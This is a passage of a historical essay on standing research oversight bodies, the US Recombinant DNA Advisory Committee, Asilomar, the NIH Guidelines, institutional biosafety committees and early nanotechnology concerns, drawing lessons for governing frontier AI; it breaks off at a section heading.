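# What standing oversight committees for recombinant DNA and nanotechnology teach AI governance

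## Recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and the idea of a standing review body

A standing review body is a permanent committee that repeatedly examines a line of research, or its products, as the work develops. It is unlike a one-off commission, which reports once and disbands. In October 1974 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, created a standing review body called the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. Britain set up its own committee in 1976, and from 2003 governments formed others to advise on nanotechnology. Some of these bodies held approval authority, the power to decide whether a project may go ahead, while others gave non-binding advice. Most have since lost their powers or closed.

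Their record matters to people who want a similar body for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the companies that build them. These companies train a model on huge amounts of text and other data, and the same model can then write software, work through a mathematical proof or help plan a laboratory experiment. Nobody fully knows what a new model can do, or what harm it could help cause, until people have tested it. Biologists were in a somewhat similar position with their new molecules in 1973.

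### How scientists make recombinant DNA

The method starts with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA wherever a particular sequence of chemical letters occurs. Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated one called EcoRI, which cuts at the sequence GAATTC. In *Wonderful Life*, an interview with Gitschier, Boyer recalls working out that sequence overnight. EcoRI cuts the two strands of the double helix a few letters apart, leaving a short single-stranded tail on each cut end. Biologists call these tails sticky ends because any two made by the same enzyme will pair up, even if the DNA comes from different organisms.

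To copy a frog gene, a scientist cuts frog DNA with the enzyme EcoRI and uses the same enzyme to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, separately from the chromosome. In a test tube, the frog fragment and the opened plasmid join at their sticky ends, and another enzyme, ligase, seals the joins. The scientist then mixes the plasmids with *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a common gut bacterium, but only some of the bacteria take one up. If the plasmid also carries a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, that antibiotic kills the bacteria without a plasmid, and each survivor grows into a colony whose cells carry copies of the frog gene.

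This is roughly what happened in 1973. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how John Morrow, a graduate student at Stanford University, supplied purified frog DNA, while Boyer supplied the enzyme and the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen supplied the plasmid. The bacteria copied the frog DNA and transcribed it into RNA, the first step by which a cell uses a gene. A year earlier, Morrow's fellow student Janet Mertz, working with Ronald Davis, had shown how much EcoRI simplified the joining of DNA. Joining DNA had previously required a very well-stocked biochemistry department. A laboratory now needed little more than the enzyme, ligase and a suitable plasmid, so more people would soon be able to try it.

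### What they feared

Mertz had planned a similar experiment before Morrow, with more worrying material. Her supervisor, the biochemist Paul Berg, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine. Mertz wanted to copy SV40 genes in *E. coli*. She described the plan at a summer course in 1971, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human intestine, and Pollack feared that escaped bacteria could carry a cancer-causing gene into the population. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former NIH director, Berg consulted other scientists and that autumn postponed putting the hybrid DNA into bacteria.

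The other fear was that an antibiotic resistance gene that a scientist put into a harmless strain of bacteria could end up in a dangerous one, because bacteria pass plasmids to one another, sometimes to species that cause disease. In June 1973 Boyer told a research conference in New Hampshire that he and Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning the participants who had not yet left voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973) wrote to its president asking for a study committee, but did not ask anyone to stop work.

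### The 1974 letter

The Academy turned to Berg, who met a handful of colleagues in April 1974. Their letter appeared in July with eleven signatures, Boyer's and Cohen's among them. Later summaries often describe a halt to recombinant DNA research as a whole, but Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked for less than that. They called on scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

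- making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not already have;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

They asked scientists only to carefully weigh any plan to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, because animal DNA often contains sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. Morrow's frog experiment would have fallen into this category.

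The letter also asked the NIH director to consider setting up an advisory committee to oversee experiments measuring the hazards, develop ways to stop the molecules spreading, and write guidelines for laboratories. Fourth, it called for an international meeting early in 1975. The signatories conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would mean giving up some worthwhile science.

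Thirty years later, Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that the moratorium was "universally observed". He may well be right, but he was the letter's first signatory, and the letter did not assign anyone to check compliance.

### Asilomar and the matching of precautions to risk

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They disagreed about the danger. Two British scientists presented evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the pause lifted without detailed restrictions. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, alone wrote a minority report asking for tighter conditions on work with animal viruses. Fredrickson points out that the dispute was hard to settle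 because the experiments that could have supplied the answers were the ones under suspicion. At the end, Berg called for a show of hands on a provisional statement, and only four or five people voted against it.

The final *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) rests on the single principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment could be physical, such as cabinets and air locks, or biological, using host bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive or spread outside the laboratory. The statement sorted experiments into four levels.

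| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Copying DNA from cold-blooded animals, unless the organism makes a dangerous product |
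| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened hosts and plasmids | Copying DNA from mammals or birds |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested hosts | Adding drug resistance to a highly virulent human pathogen |

Some experiments fell above these levels and were not to be done yet, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. Precautions were to start strict and change as evidence came in.

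The statement also contains the argument for a standing review body, though it does not use the term. According to the statement, nobody could foresee the whole range of future experiments, so scientists would have to keep reassessing the risks, and it suggested annual workshops for this. In the United States, the RAC took on this task. It held its first meeting the day after the conference closed and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH Guidelines replaced those rules in 1976.

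### What nanotechnology is, and why size can change toxicity

Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials with structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. An engineered nanomaterial can behave differently from the same substance in bulk, including in the body.

Much of the difference comes from surface area, because a solid reacts with its surroundings at its surface. A cube one centimetre across has 6 square centimetres of surface. Divided into cubes ten nanometres across, the same material has 600 square metres. Very small particles can also reach places that larger grains do not, such as the depths of the lung and the inside of cells. Shape matters too, because long, thin, durable fibres can lodge in lung tissue, as asbestos does. These properties do not make nanomaterials dangerous as a class, but they do mean that a safety test on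 the bulk substance may not hold for the nanoscale form, and that a rule based on chemical formula alone does not distinguish the two.

Public worry about nanotechnology in the early 2000s ranged more widely. Andrew Maynard, who co-chaired a US government working group on nanotechnology's environmental and health implications, recalls with a co-author in The Conversation that campaigners disputed the industry's assurances of safety. Some people feared "gray goo", in which self-replicating machines turn all matter on Earth into copies of themselves. Congress passed a nanotechnology research act in 2003. The practical problem differed from the one at Asilomar because a particle of silver cannot multiply as an escaped bacterium can, and because people encounter nanomaterials in factories and finished goods as well as in laboratories. Oversight of nanotechnology therefore has to cover products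 and workplaces, and a committee that reads research proposals sees very little of either.

### Four questions for every body

Committees with similar names have held very different powers, so it helps to ask the same questions about each. The 1974 pause, which had no standing committee behind it, is a simple first case.

1. What triggers review? The letter named two types of experiment, and most scientists could tell whether their own work fell under it. A trigger that depends on someone's estimate of danger is harder to apply and easier to argue around.
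2. Who sits on the body? The letter's signatories were scientists, several of them active in recombinant DNA work. They understood the experiments and had a personal stake in them.
3. What happens to someone who ignores its view? In 1974, the disapproval of colleagues and probably nothing else.
4. Who can change or close it? The people whom the pause restrained ended it themselves, at Asilomar.

The third answer depends largely on whether a body is backed by a statute or a funding condition, or can only give advice. A statute binds everyone within its scope, whoever pays for the work, and courts can enforce it. A funding condition binds institutions that accept public money, and the penalty for breaking it is losing that money. A company that spends only its own money can ignore the condition. Advice binds nobody, although people may follow it out of respect or fear of embarrassment.

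The United States controlled recombinant DNA research through conditions on NIH funding. Congress debated bills in the 1970s but passed none. However, the NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains. A later committee shows how little a body can do without such power. In 1985 the White House science office set up a group of senior officials from five agencies to coordinate biotechnology policy. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed rules that other members opposed, the group, which had no statutory authority, could not settle the dispute. It had stopped functioning by 1989, according to the policy brief *A call for congressional action* (2025).

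### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs how most such committees work. Marchsteiner explains in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* that it generally covers any committee that the President or an agency establishes or uses and that has at least one member who is not a federal employee. The current text is in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. A committee must have a charter on file before it meets. The government must announce each meeting in advance in the Federal Register, its official gazette, and open the meeting to the public. Interested people may speak or send in statements, within reasonable rules. The committee must keep detailed minutes, and the public may inspect and copy its papers, subject to the exemptions in freedom of information law. An agency head may close part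 of a meeting but must give the reasons in writing.

The Act also limits a committee to advising a federal officer, who makes the decision, unless a statute or the President provides otherwise. So even when an American committee "approves" an experiment, an official normally has the final say. An agency head can create a committee without a vote in Congress by formally finding that it serves the public interest, and a committee created only on that basis is similarly easy to close. The Act does not cover a panel that a private company convenes for itself, so the panel does not have to announce its meetings or publish minutes.

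### What would count as influence

The better way to judge these committees is by whether they changed what researchers did, because nobody can tell how many accidents they prevented. Berg reports that scientists have carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments with no documented hazard to public health. If most of that work was safe all along, the accident record would look the same whether the committee was superb or useless.

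The early history shows how easy it is to misjudge why researchers changed their experiments. Berg put off his tumour-virus experiment in 1971, three years before the RAC existed, so such a change may not need a committee. Morrow chose frog DNA partly because it would raise fewer safety concerns and partly because he had a very pure supply of it. Better evidence of outside influence comes from Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama. A month after the 1974 letter appeared, Curtiss sent its signatories a 16-page memorandum pledging to cease experiments of the first type, which he already had under way, and gave the letter as his reason. His pledge does not prove that the work stopped, but it is hard to see why he would have made it that month without the letter.

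Evidence that a standing body affects research would be a project that it refused or sent back for redesign, or a difference in practice between laboratories under its rules and similar ones outside them. Counts of meetings and reports provide very little evidence of this. Some effects will be missing from the committee's files, because a researcher who expects a refusal may never submit the proposal. Interviews and laboratory records can recover some of these cases, though people asked years later may misremember why they dropped an idea.

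## The US Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee and laboratory research, 1974 to 1984

The 1974 letter had asked the director of the NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee, but it was the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department contained the NIH, who established the RAC on 7 October 1974. In December, Lamont-Havers (1974), an NIH official, gave Paul Berg that date in reply to a letter asking what the NIH had done. Lamont-Havers conceded that progress had been slow and blamed the Federal Advisory Committee Act and the department's own procedures.

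Donald Fredrickson became NIH director in July 1975, after the RAC had already met twice, so he could not have founded it as director. Robert Stone had run the NIH from May 1973 until 31 January 1975, according to the official biography, NIH's *Robert S. Stone, M.D*. Histories, including the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), often name Fredrickson as the director who founded the committee, probably because he did a great deal to shape it after he took over.

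### Who sat on it

The Institute of Medicine also reports that the original plan gave a third of the seats to nonscientists. The membership lists do not support this. All thirteen members listed for the first meeting, in February 1975, were scientists or physicians. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) reprints the July 1976 list, which has one nonscientist, Emmette Redford, a professor of government at the University of Texas. The RAC had asked for a nonscientist, and by then the NIH had also nominated an ethicist.

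The committee gained many lay members only after Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, ordered an expansion in 1978. They included Ray Thornton, a former congressman who later chaired the committee. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and several other scientists protested because they feared that laymen would not understand the science.

Some of the scientists had a direct interest in the outcome. David Hogness of Stanford, who led the first drafting group, had signed the 1974 letter and was cloning fruit-fly DNA. Roy Curtiss, who had pledged in 1974 to stop some of his own experiments, built the weakened strain of *E. coli* that the committee later recommended for certification. The field was only about two years old, so people who understood the work and had no stake in it would have been hard to find.

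### Writing the Guidelines

The RAC spent most of 1975 working on the Guidelines. Hogness's group produced a draft, and the full committee reworked it at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July. Letters of complaint followed, most of them from people who thought the draft was too lax. A second group, under the biophysicist Elizabeth Kutter, wrote another version. In December the members compared the three texts line by line and voted on each item, often adding new material. This account comes from NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), which reprints the Guidelines with Fredrickson's reasons for issuing them.

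Before signing the result, Fredrickson put it to a second panel, the Director's Advisory Committee, and added consultants in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment for a public meeting in February 1976. He then sent a list of questions back to the RAC. The members voted eight to four on one of them, in favour of easier conditions for DNA from the embryos of frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates, and Fredrickson accepted the majority view.

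Fredrickson also overruled the committee on environmental release and laboratory inspections. The RAC's draft would have allowed the release of engineered organisms into the environment once tests left no reasonable doubt that they were safe, but he banned it outright. The RAC thought local committees might not need to inspect the lowest grade of laboratory, but he required them to inspect every grade. The Guidelines took effect on 23 June 1976.

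### Physical and biological containment

The Guidelines kept Asilomar's four grades of laboratory, with broadly similar precautions, and labelled them P1 to P4 (P for "physical"). P1 was an ordinary laboratory with open benches. In P3, researchers opened vessels only inside a safety cabinet. P4 was a separate building or a sealed suite, where workers handled the material through gloves attached to gas-tight cabinets.

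A second scale, EK1 to EK3, measured biological containment for *E. coli* K-12.

- EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with a plasmid that could not transfer itself to another bacterium, or with a suitable virus as the carrier.
- EK2 meant a bacterium or carrier that mutations had weakened further. In laboratory tests, no more than one in 100 million copies of a marker gene on the carrier could survive outside special laboratory conditions.
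- EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates. By January 1977 nobody had submitted one for approval.

A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so 10,000 would survive at the EK2 rate of one in 100 million. But a worker who accidentally swallowed a thousand bacteria would almost certainly have no survivors to pass on. The Guidelines therefore always specified both a P level and an EK level, so that each could still provide protection if the other failed.

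The NIH also expected natural bacteria to outcompete engineered ones, because a bacterium carrying foreign DNA usually grows more slowly than its natural relatives. In the agency's example, a new strain starts as 90 percent of a population and grows 10 percent more slowly than the rest. After 207 generations, a little over a week if the bacteria divide about once an hour, it makes up only one in a million. The argument fails if the new gene helps the bacterium, as an antibiotic resistance gene does in a patient taking that antibiotic.

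Some experiments were off limits at any level. The Guidelines kept Asilomar's bans on DNA from the more dangerous pathogens and on growing more than ten litres of a harmful culture, though the RAC could now make exceptions to the ten-litre limit. As Singer lists the other prohibitions, researchers were not to:

- use DNA from tumour viruses above the lowest risk class;
- deliberately clone genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom;
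- make plant pathogens more virulent or able to attack more species;
- release any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment;
- give a microbe resistance to a drug if it did not acquire that resistance naturally and the change could undermine treatment.

The 1976 Guidelines were considerably stricter than the Asilomar statement. As worded, the statement allowed researchers to put the part of the monkey virus SV40 that does not cause cancer into *E. coli* with minimal precautions, whereas the Guidelines required P3 or P4 containment.

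### Cloning mouse DNA in 1976

To isolate a gene from a mouse, a biologist would usually run a "shotgun" experiment, cutting up all of the mouse's DNA, putting the fragments into many bacteria and then searching for the colony that held the right piece. Shotgun experiments with DNA from mammals other than primates required P3 and EK2. Plant DNA usually required only P2 and EK1. Monkey or human DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, a system that did not exist.

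The ranking rested on guesses that DNA from a close relative of humans was more likely to make a protein that would act in the human body, such as a hormone, and that the relative's tissue was more likely to harbour viruses that could infect people. Both concerns were greatest for a random mixture of fragments, because nobody knew what was in it. If the biologist first purified the fragment to 99 percent and showed that it carried no harmful genes, she could drop one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. If she instead did the shotgun experiment first and then thoroughly characterised the colony she wanted, she could ask the NIH for permission to continue at P2 and EK1.

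The rules greatly limited work with mammalian DNA because EK2 bacteria were scarce. The RAC approved its first EK2 system only in April 1976. Curtiss's strain, χ1776, needed nutrients that are rare in the gut and died on contact with bile. Such weakened bacteria could be difficult to grow even in the laboratory. Fredrickson acknowledged that the rules for bird and mammal DNA would "effectively preclude experimentation" until useful EK2 and EK3 systems were available.

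The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows that the rules changed how laboratories worked. In September 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took its experiment to Porton Down, a British military research site, to meet the P4 requirement for human DNA. The trip failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. A rival team from the City of Hope hospital and Genentech, the company Herbert Boyer had co-founded, built the insulin gene from chemicals. A synthetic gene contained no unknown human sequences and needed much lighter precautions. Genentech's partners were expert in making DNA, so they might have chosen that route anyway, but Gilbert's group crossed the Atlantic because the rules required a sealed laboratory.

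### Who decided, and whom the rules bound

The Guidelines sorted experiments into classes in advance, and several people then checked that each project was in the right class. The RAC did not approve most experiments one by one. The NIH had considered sending every proposal to a central committee but rejected the idea because it expected the work to be almost a full-time job for members, who would be hard to find, and to leave room for arbitrary decisions.

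| Who | Main task under the 1976 scheme |
|---|---|
| Lead researcher | Assess the hazard, choose the containment levels and train the staff |
| Institution's biohazards committee | Certify the laboratory, its procedures and its staff's training |
| NIH grant reviewers | Check the proposed containment independently while judging the science |
| RAC | Propose changes to the rules, evaluate EK2 and EK3 systems, consider exceptions to the ten-litre limit and advise on hard cases |
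| NIH director | Issue and amend the Guidelines, and certify EK2 and EK3 systems on the RAC's advice |

Legally, the RAC was an advisory body. In practice, advice and decision-making were less separate, because the NIH's plan for running the scheme gave the final word on disputed cases to the agency's deputy director for science. In 1976 that was DeWitt Stetten, who also chaired the RAC.

The NIH, which was not a regulator, issued the Guidelines as a condition of funding, under its ordinary authority to support research. The 1976 text therefore bound only research that the NIH paid for. Some officials in the department wanted formal regulations, but Fredrickson wanted rules that he could change quickly as evidence came in. By January 1977, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, NASA and the federal energy research agency had agreed to apply the Guidelines to their own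 grantees. The Congressional Research Service (1982) describes how an interagency committee persuaded its other member agencies to do the same.

The December 1978 revision extended the funding condition. Any institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research now had to apply the Guidelines to all of its recombinant DNA research, whoever paid for it. A university could no longer avoid the rules by moving a project to a private grant. Companies with no NIH money were still not covered.

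### The evidence for loosening the rules

In 1976 the NIH described the hazards as entirely speculative. Over the next three years scientists collected evidence, mostly about whether E. coli K-12 could become dangerous.

About fifty specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported a consensus that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. After decades in laboratories, the strain had lost several features that a gut bacterium needs to colonise people and cause disease. Curtiss had told Fredrickson much the same in an open letter in April, after testing K-12 while trying to weaken it. His change of mind was persuasive because he had been one of the more cautious scientists in 1974. A few participants at Falmouth objected that the summary did not address the possibility that K-12 might still pass its plasmids to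 hardier gut bacteria.

At a second meeting, in Ascot, England, in January 1978, virologists considered DNA from animal viruses. They concluded that a piece of viral DNA inside K-12 was generally no more dangerous than the virus itself, and often less so.

In the best-known direct test of this, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH worked with polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, inside a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Their team put polyoma DNA into *E. coli* and fed or injected the live bacteria into mice. The bacteria did not give the mice polyoma infections. However, when the team used a bacterial virus to carry two joined copies of the polyoma DNA, injecting the purified material infected some animals. Supporters of looser rules emphasised the result with live bacteria, which were the most likely thing to escape, while critics emphasised the infections from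 injected DNA. The supporters had the better argument about laboratory accidents, but tests of one virus in one species could not establish the risk for every gene.

The full results appeared in March 1979, three months after the NIH completed its first large revision. So the 1978 loosening rested mainly on what was already known about K-12 and on the judgement of experts, many of whom wanted to use the technique. Their judgement may still have been right, and nothing since has overturned it.

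### The same experiment in 1978, 1980 and 1981

Revising the Guidelines took about as much argument as writing them. The Director's Advisory Committee met to discuss the revision in December 1977 (National Library of Medicine, *NIH Director's Advisory Committee meets to discuss recombinant DNA guidelines*, 1977), and another year passed before Califano approved a text.

For the biologist with her mouse DNA, the levels fell quickly.

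| Version of the Guidelines | Shotgun cloning of mouse DNA in K-12 |
|---|---|
| June 1976 | P3 with EK2 |
| December 1978 | P2 with EK2 |
| January 1980 | P1 with EK1, after notifying the local committee |
| 1981 | Exempt, with P1 recommended as good practice |

In 1976, a researcher doing this experiment needed a specially ventilated laboratory and a fragile host strain that few people had learned to grow. By 1981, she could do it without anyone's permission on an open bench, using ordinary E. coli K-12.

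The 1978 revision also exempted five classes of experiment, such as joining DNA from species that already exchange genes in nature. By estimates at the time, these made up about a third of all recombinant DNA work. The K-12 decisions mattered more, because most researchers used that strain. In 1979 the RAC recommended exempting most K-12 experiments, but Fredrickson first moved them to the lowest containment level. The full exemption came in 1981 and covered roughly four-fifths of experiments or more. Case-by-case review replaced the prohibition on experiments with dangerous pathogens and toxin genes, so the RAC remained involved in a small number of unusual proposals.

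In 1981 two RAC members, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed going further by turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code. The committee was at first receptive, but in February 1982 it instead backed a simpler text from Susan Gottesman, an NIH geneticist, that kept the funding sanction. By then the RAC had given up most of its control over routine research, but it was unwilling to lose its means of enforcing the remaining rules.

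### Why companies complied

Fredrickson met company representatives on 2 June 1976, three weeks before he issued the Guidelines, and the drug manufacturers' trade association agreed to form a committee to review them. The Congressional Research Service found in 1982 that most of industry was complying voluntarily. Many companies also sent the RAC details of projects they had no duty to disclose. Genentech and Eli Lilly, for example, sought its approval to grow insulin-producing bacteria in volumes above ten litres. The RAC closed parts of its meetings to protect trade secrets.

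Companies had practical reasons to cooperate. A firm that had ignored the national safety standard would have had a weak defense in court after an accident. Firms also hired from universities and worked with them, so their scientists already knew the rules. And in 1977 it looked quite likely that Congress would pass a law if industry did not comply voluntarily. The cost of complying then fell with each revision of the Guidelines, so voluntary compliance was never tested against a rule that stayed expensive for long. No agency had the power to inspect private laboratories for compliance with the Guidelines, so nobody can say exactly how fully companies complied.

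### The bills that failed

The main reason for legislation was that the NIH Guidelines did not cover all research. In July 1976, within weeks of their release, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Ford to find ways to apply them to all research, including private work. Several bills followed in 1977. Kennedy's would have moved control of recombinant DNA regulation from the NIH to a new national commission. A bill from Paul Rogers, who chaired the House subcommittee on health, would have left it with the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare. Both bills would have covered companies.

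At first many scientists accepted that some law was coming and argued mainly about its content. They wanted one national standard, because cities such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, had begun making their own rules. Kennedy's bill left more room for local rules than they liked, and they feared that his commission would punish honest mistakes and treat their field as uniquely dangerous. The American Society for Microbiology organised a lobbying campaign against it.

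The summer's scientific news strengthened their case. Gorbach's letter from Falmouth circulated in Congress well before the full proceedings were in print. Stanley Cohen reported that living bacteria could join foreign DNA using the same enzymes that scientists used in test tubes, and argued that the new molecules were less novel than people had feared. Cohen had carefully arranged the conditions, so the experiment showed that such joining was possible but gave little evidence of how often it happened in nature.

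Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in September 1977. The House version stalled in committee, and attempts to revive legislation in 1978 also failed. The evidence and the lobbying came at the same time, so it is hard to tell which defeated the bills. Both probably mattered less after December 1978, when the wider funding condition and Califano's new lay members addressed some of the complaints that had led to the bills.

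### The ice-minus case

The ban on releasing organisms was absolute until the 1978 revision, which let the NIH director make exceptions on the RAC's advice. In 1982 Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, plant pathologists at the University of California, Berkeley, asked for an exception. They had altered *Pseudomonas syringae*, a bacterium that lives on leaves, by deleting the gene for a protein on which ice crystals form. Spraying enough of these "ice-minus" bacteria on potato plants might crowd out the natural kind and protect the crop from light frosts.

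The RAC first supported the trial by seven votes to five, with two abstentions, and the NIH director, by then James Wyngaarden, asked for more information. The researchers revised their plan, and in April 1983 the committee voted for it 19 to 0. Wyngaarden approved it in June.

The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group led by Jeremy Rifkin, then sued. Its case, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, rested on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. The Act applied to the NIH's decision to approve the university's experiment, though not to the experiment itself.

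The NIH had dealt with this law before. In 1976 Fredrickson issued the Guidelines before finishing an environmental impact statement, arguing that waiting would leave the public less protected, and he published a draft of the statement that September. In 1978 a resident of Frederick, Maryland, tried to use the same Act to stop the polyoma experiment at nearby Fort Detrick. The judge in that case was satisfied with the agency's study of contained research and let the work go ahead. The NIH had not done an equivalent study of deliberate release, although Fredrickson had written in 1976 that any future change to the ban should take the environmental effects into account.

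In May 1984 Judge John Sirica stopped the potato trial and barred the NIH from approving other releases by the institutions it funded. An appeals court upheld the order against the potato trial in February 1985 but lifted the broader ban. The judges found that the NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the field and what they might do there, but did not find that the experiment was dangerous. The RAC's members may well have thought about dispersal, but the written record, including the committee's minutes, contained very little of their reasoning.

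The ruling blocked a university that had submitted to review, while a private company with no NIH funding did not need NIH approval. Advanced Genetic Sciences, which was developing its own ice-minus bacteria, instead had to deal with the Environmental Protection Agency, which had statutory power over pesticides and treated the bacteria as a pesticide. The company sprayed its bacteria on strawberry plants in Brentwood, California, on 24 April 1987. Lindow's team planted its treated potatoes at Tulelake five days later, more than four years after first asking the RAC.

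## Local biosafety committees and the enforcement of the rules

The RAC debated the ice-minus potato trial at length, but most experiments covered by the NIH Guidelines went for review only to a committee at the researcher's own university or company. This committee's earlier job was to certify laboratories. From December 1978 onward, revisions of the Guidelines also gave it most of the decisions about individual experiments, and it took its present name, the institutional biosafety committee (IBC).

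### How local review works

An IBC must have at least five members, who together know enough to judge the safety of recombinant DNA work. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution. The institution appoints all of them, including the outsiders.

The researcher first works out which class her experiment belongs to and files a registration document. It gives the source and nature of the DNA, the host and the carrier, any protein she expects the foreign gene to make, and the containment she proposes. The committee then checks her choice of containment, her facilities and her training. At Virginia Tech, where the insect geneticist Zach Adelman chaired the IBC, applications ran 50 to 100 pages. Adelman sent some to specialists elsewhere when nobody on campus knew the organism, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional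 Biosafety Committees* (2022).

Under the current Guidelines, the class of experiment determines whether she has to wait.

| What must happen before work starts | Example |
|---|---|
| The IBC and the NIH director both approve | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug, if that could undermine treatment |
| The IBC and NIH staff both approve | Cloning the gene for a toxin that kills in minute doses |
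| The IBC approves | Most engineering of disease-causing microbes |
| Nothing, but the researcher notifies the IBC as she starts | Making a genetically modified mouse that needs only basic precautions |
| Nothing | Most cloning in ordinary *E. coli* K-12 |

Once work has begun, institutions must report significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses to the NIH within 30 days, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. They must report immediately if a spill clearly exposes someone in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, or may have exposed someone in a level 3 or 4 laboratory. An IBC also needs the NIH's permission to lower a project's containment level.

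### What happened to people who broke the rules

In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, led by William Rutter and Howard Goodman, was trying to put the rat insulin gene into bacteria. The rules required a certified EK2 system for rat DNA, which meant using specially weakened bacteria or plasmids. The team used pBR322, a convenient new plasmid from Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the same university. The RAC had recommended the plasmid in January, but the NIH did not certify it until July. The researchers later blamed confusion between recommendation and certification. They destroyed the bacteria, repeated the work with a certified plasmid and published in June without mentioning the first attempt. The journalist Nicholas Wade revealed the first attempt in *Science* in September, while Congress was considering bills on recombinant DNA, and a Senate subcommittee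 questioned Rutter and Boyer in November. The penalty was public embarrassment, and the NIH did not withdraw any funding.

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, faced much more serious consequences. In July 1980 he treated two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, who had beta-thalassaemia, an inherited disease in which the body makes too little haemoglobin. He removed some of their bone marrow cells, exposed the cells to genes that he hoped would correct the defect, and returned the cells to the patients. His university's committee on human subjects had not approved the experiment. Cline had told the Israeli reviewers that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he used it anyway. As far as anyone knows, the treatment neither helped nor harmed the patients.

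The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story that October. An NIH inquiry concluded in 1981 that Cline had violated both the federal rules on human subjects and the recombinant DNA Guidelines. The NIH censured him, required him for three years to get its approval before doing any more work of this kind, and sent its findings to the reviewers of his grant applications. He lost some of his NIH grants and resigned as head of his division.

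The third case comes from *Biotechnology* (1987), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In June 1987 Gary Strobel, a plant pathologist at Montana State University, asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about testing an altered bacterium against Dutch elm disease. An official told him he needed approval first. He applied on 15 June and, three days later, without waiting for an answer, put the bacteria into 14 elm trees on campus. He wrote to his IBC in July, after the experiment had started. It later emerged that he had run similar trials in four states, some as early as 1983.

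Strobel first called the test "civil disobedience", because he did not want the review to interfere with his field-testing schedule. He later said he had spoken in anger and been wrong. He destroyed the trees himself. The university president reprimanded him, and the EPA told him any future application would need a co-sponsor and prior review by his IBC. The committee's chairman had wanted stronger sanctions. An EPA official admitted that the agency's sanctions were mild but said it could do nothing else.

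The Montana committee also decided that the NIH Guidelines probably did not apply, because the bacterium seemed to contain no recombinant DNA. The EPA's rules did apply and rested on a statute, yet Strobel got off far more lightly than Cline, so a statute evidently does not guarantee a heavy penalty. Cline had experimented on patients and depended on the agency that was judging him, which probably explains most of the difference. Journalists made the first two cases public and Strobel reported himself, so none of the three cases is a good example of a local committee catching a violation through its own checks.

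### How well the committees work

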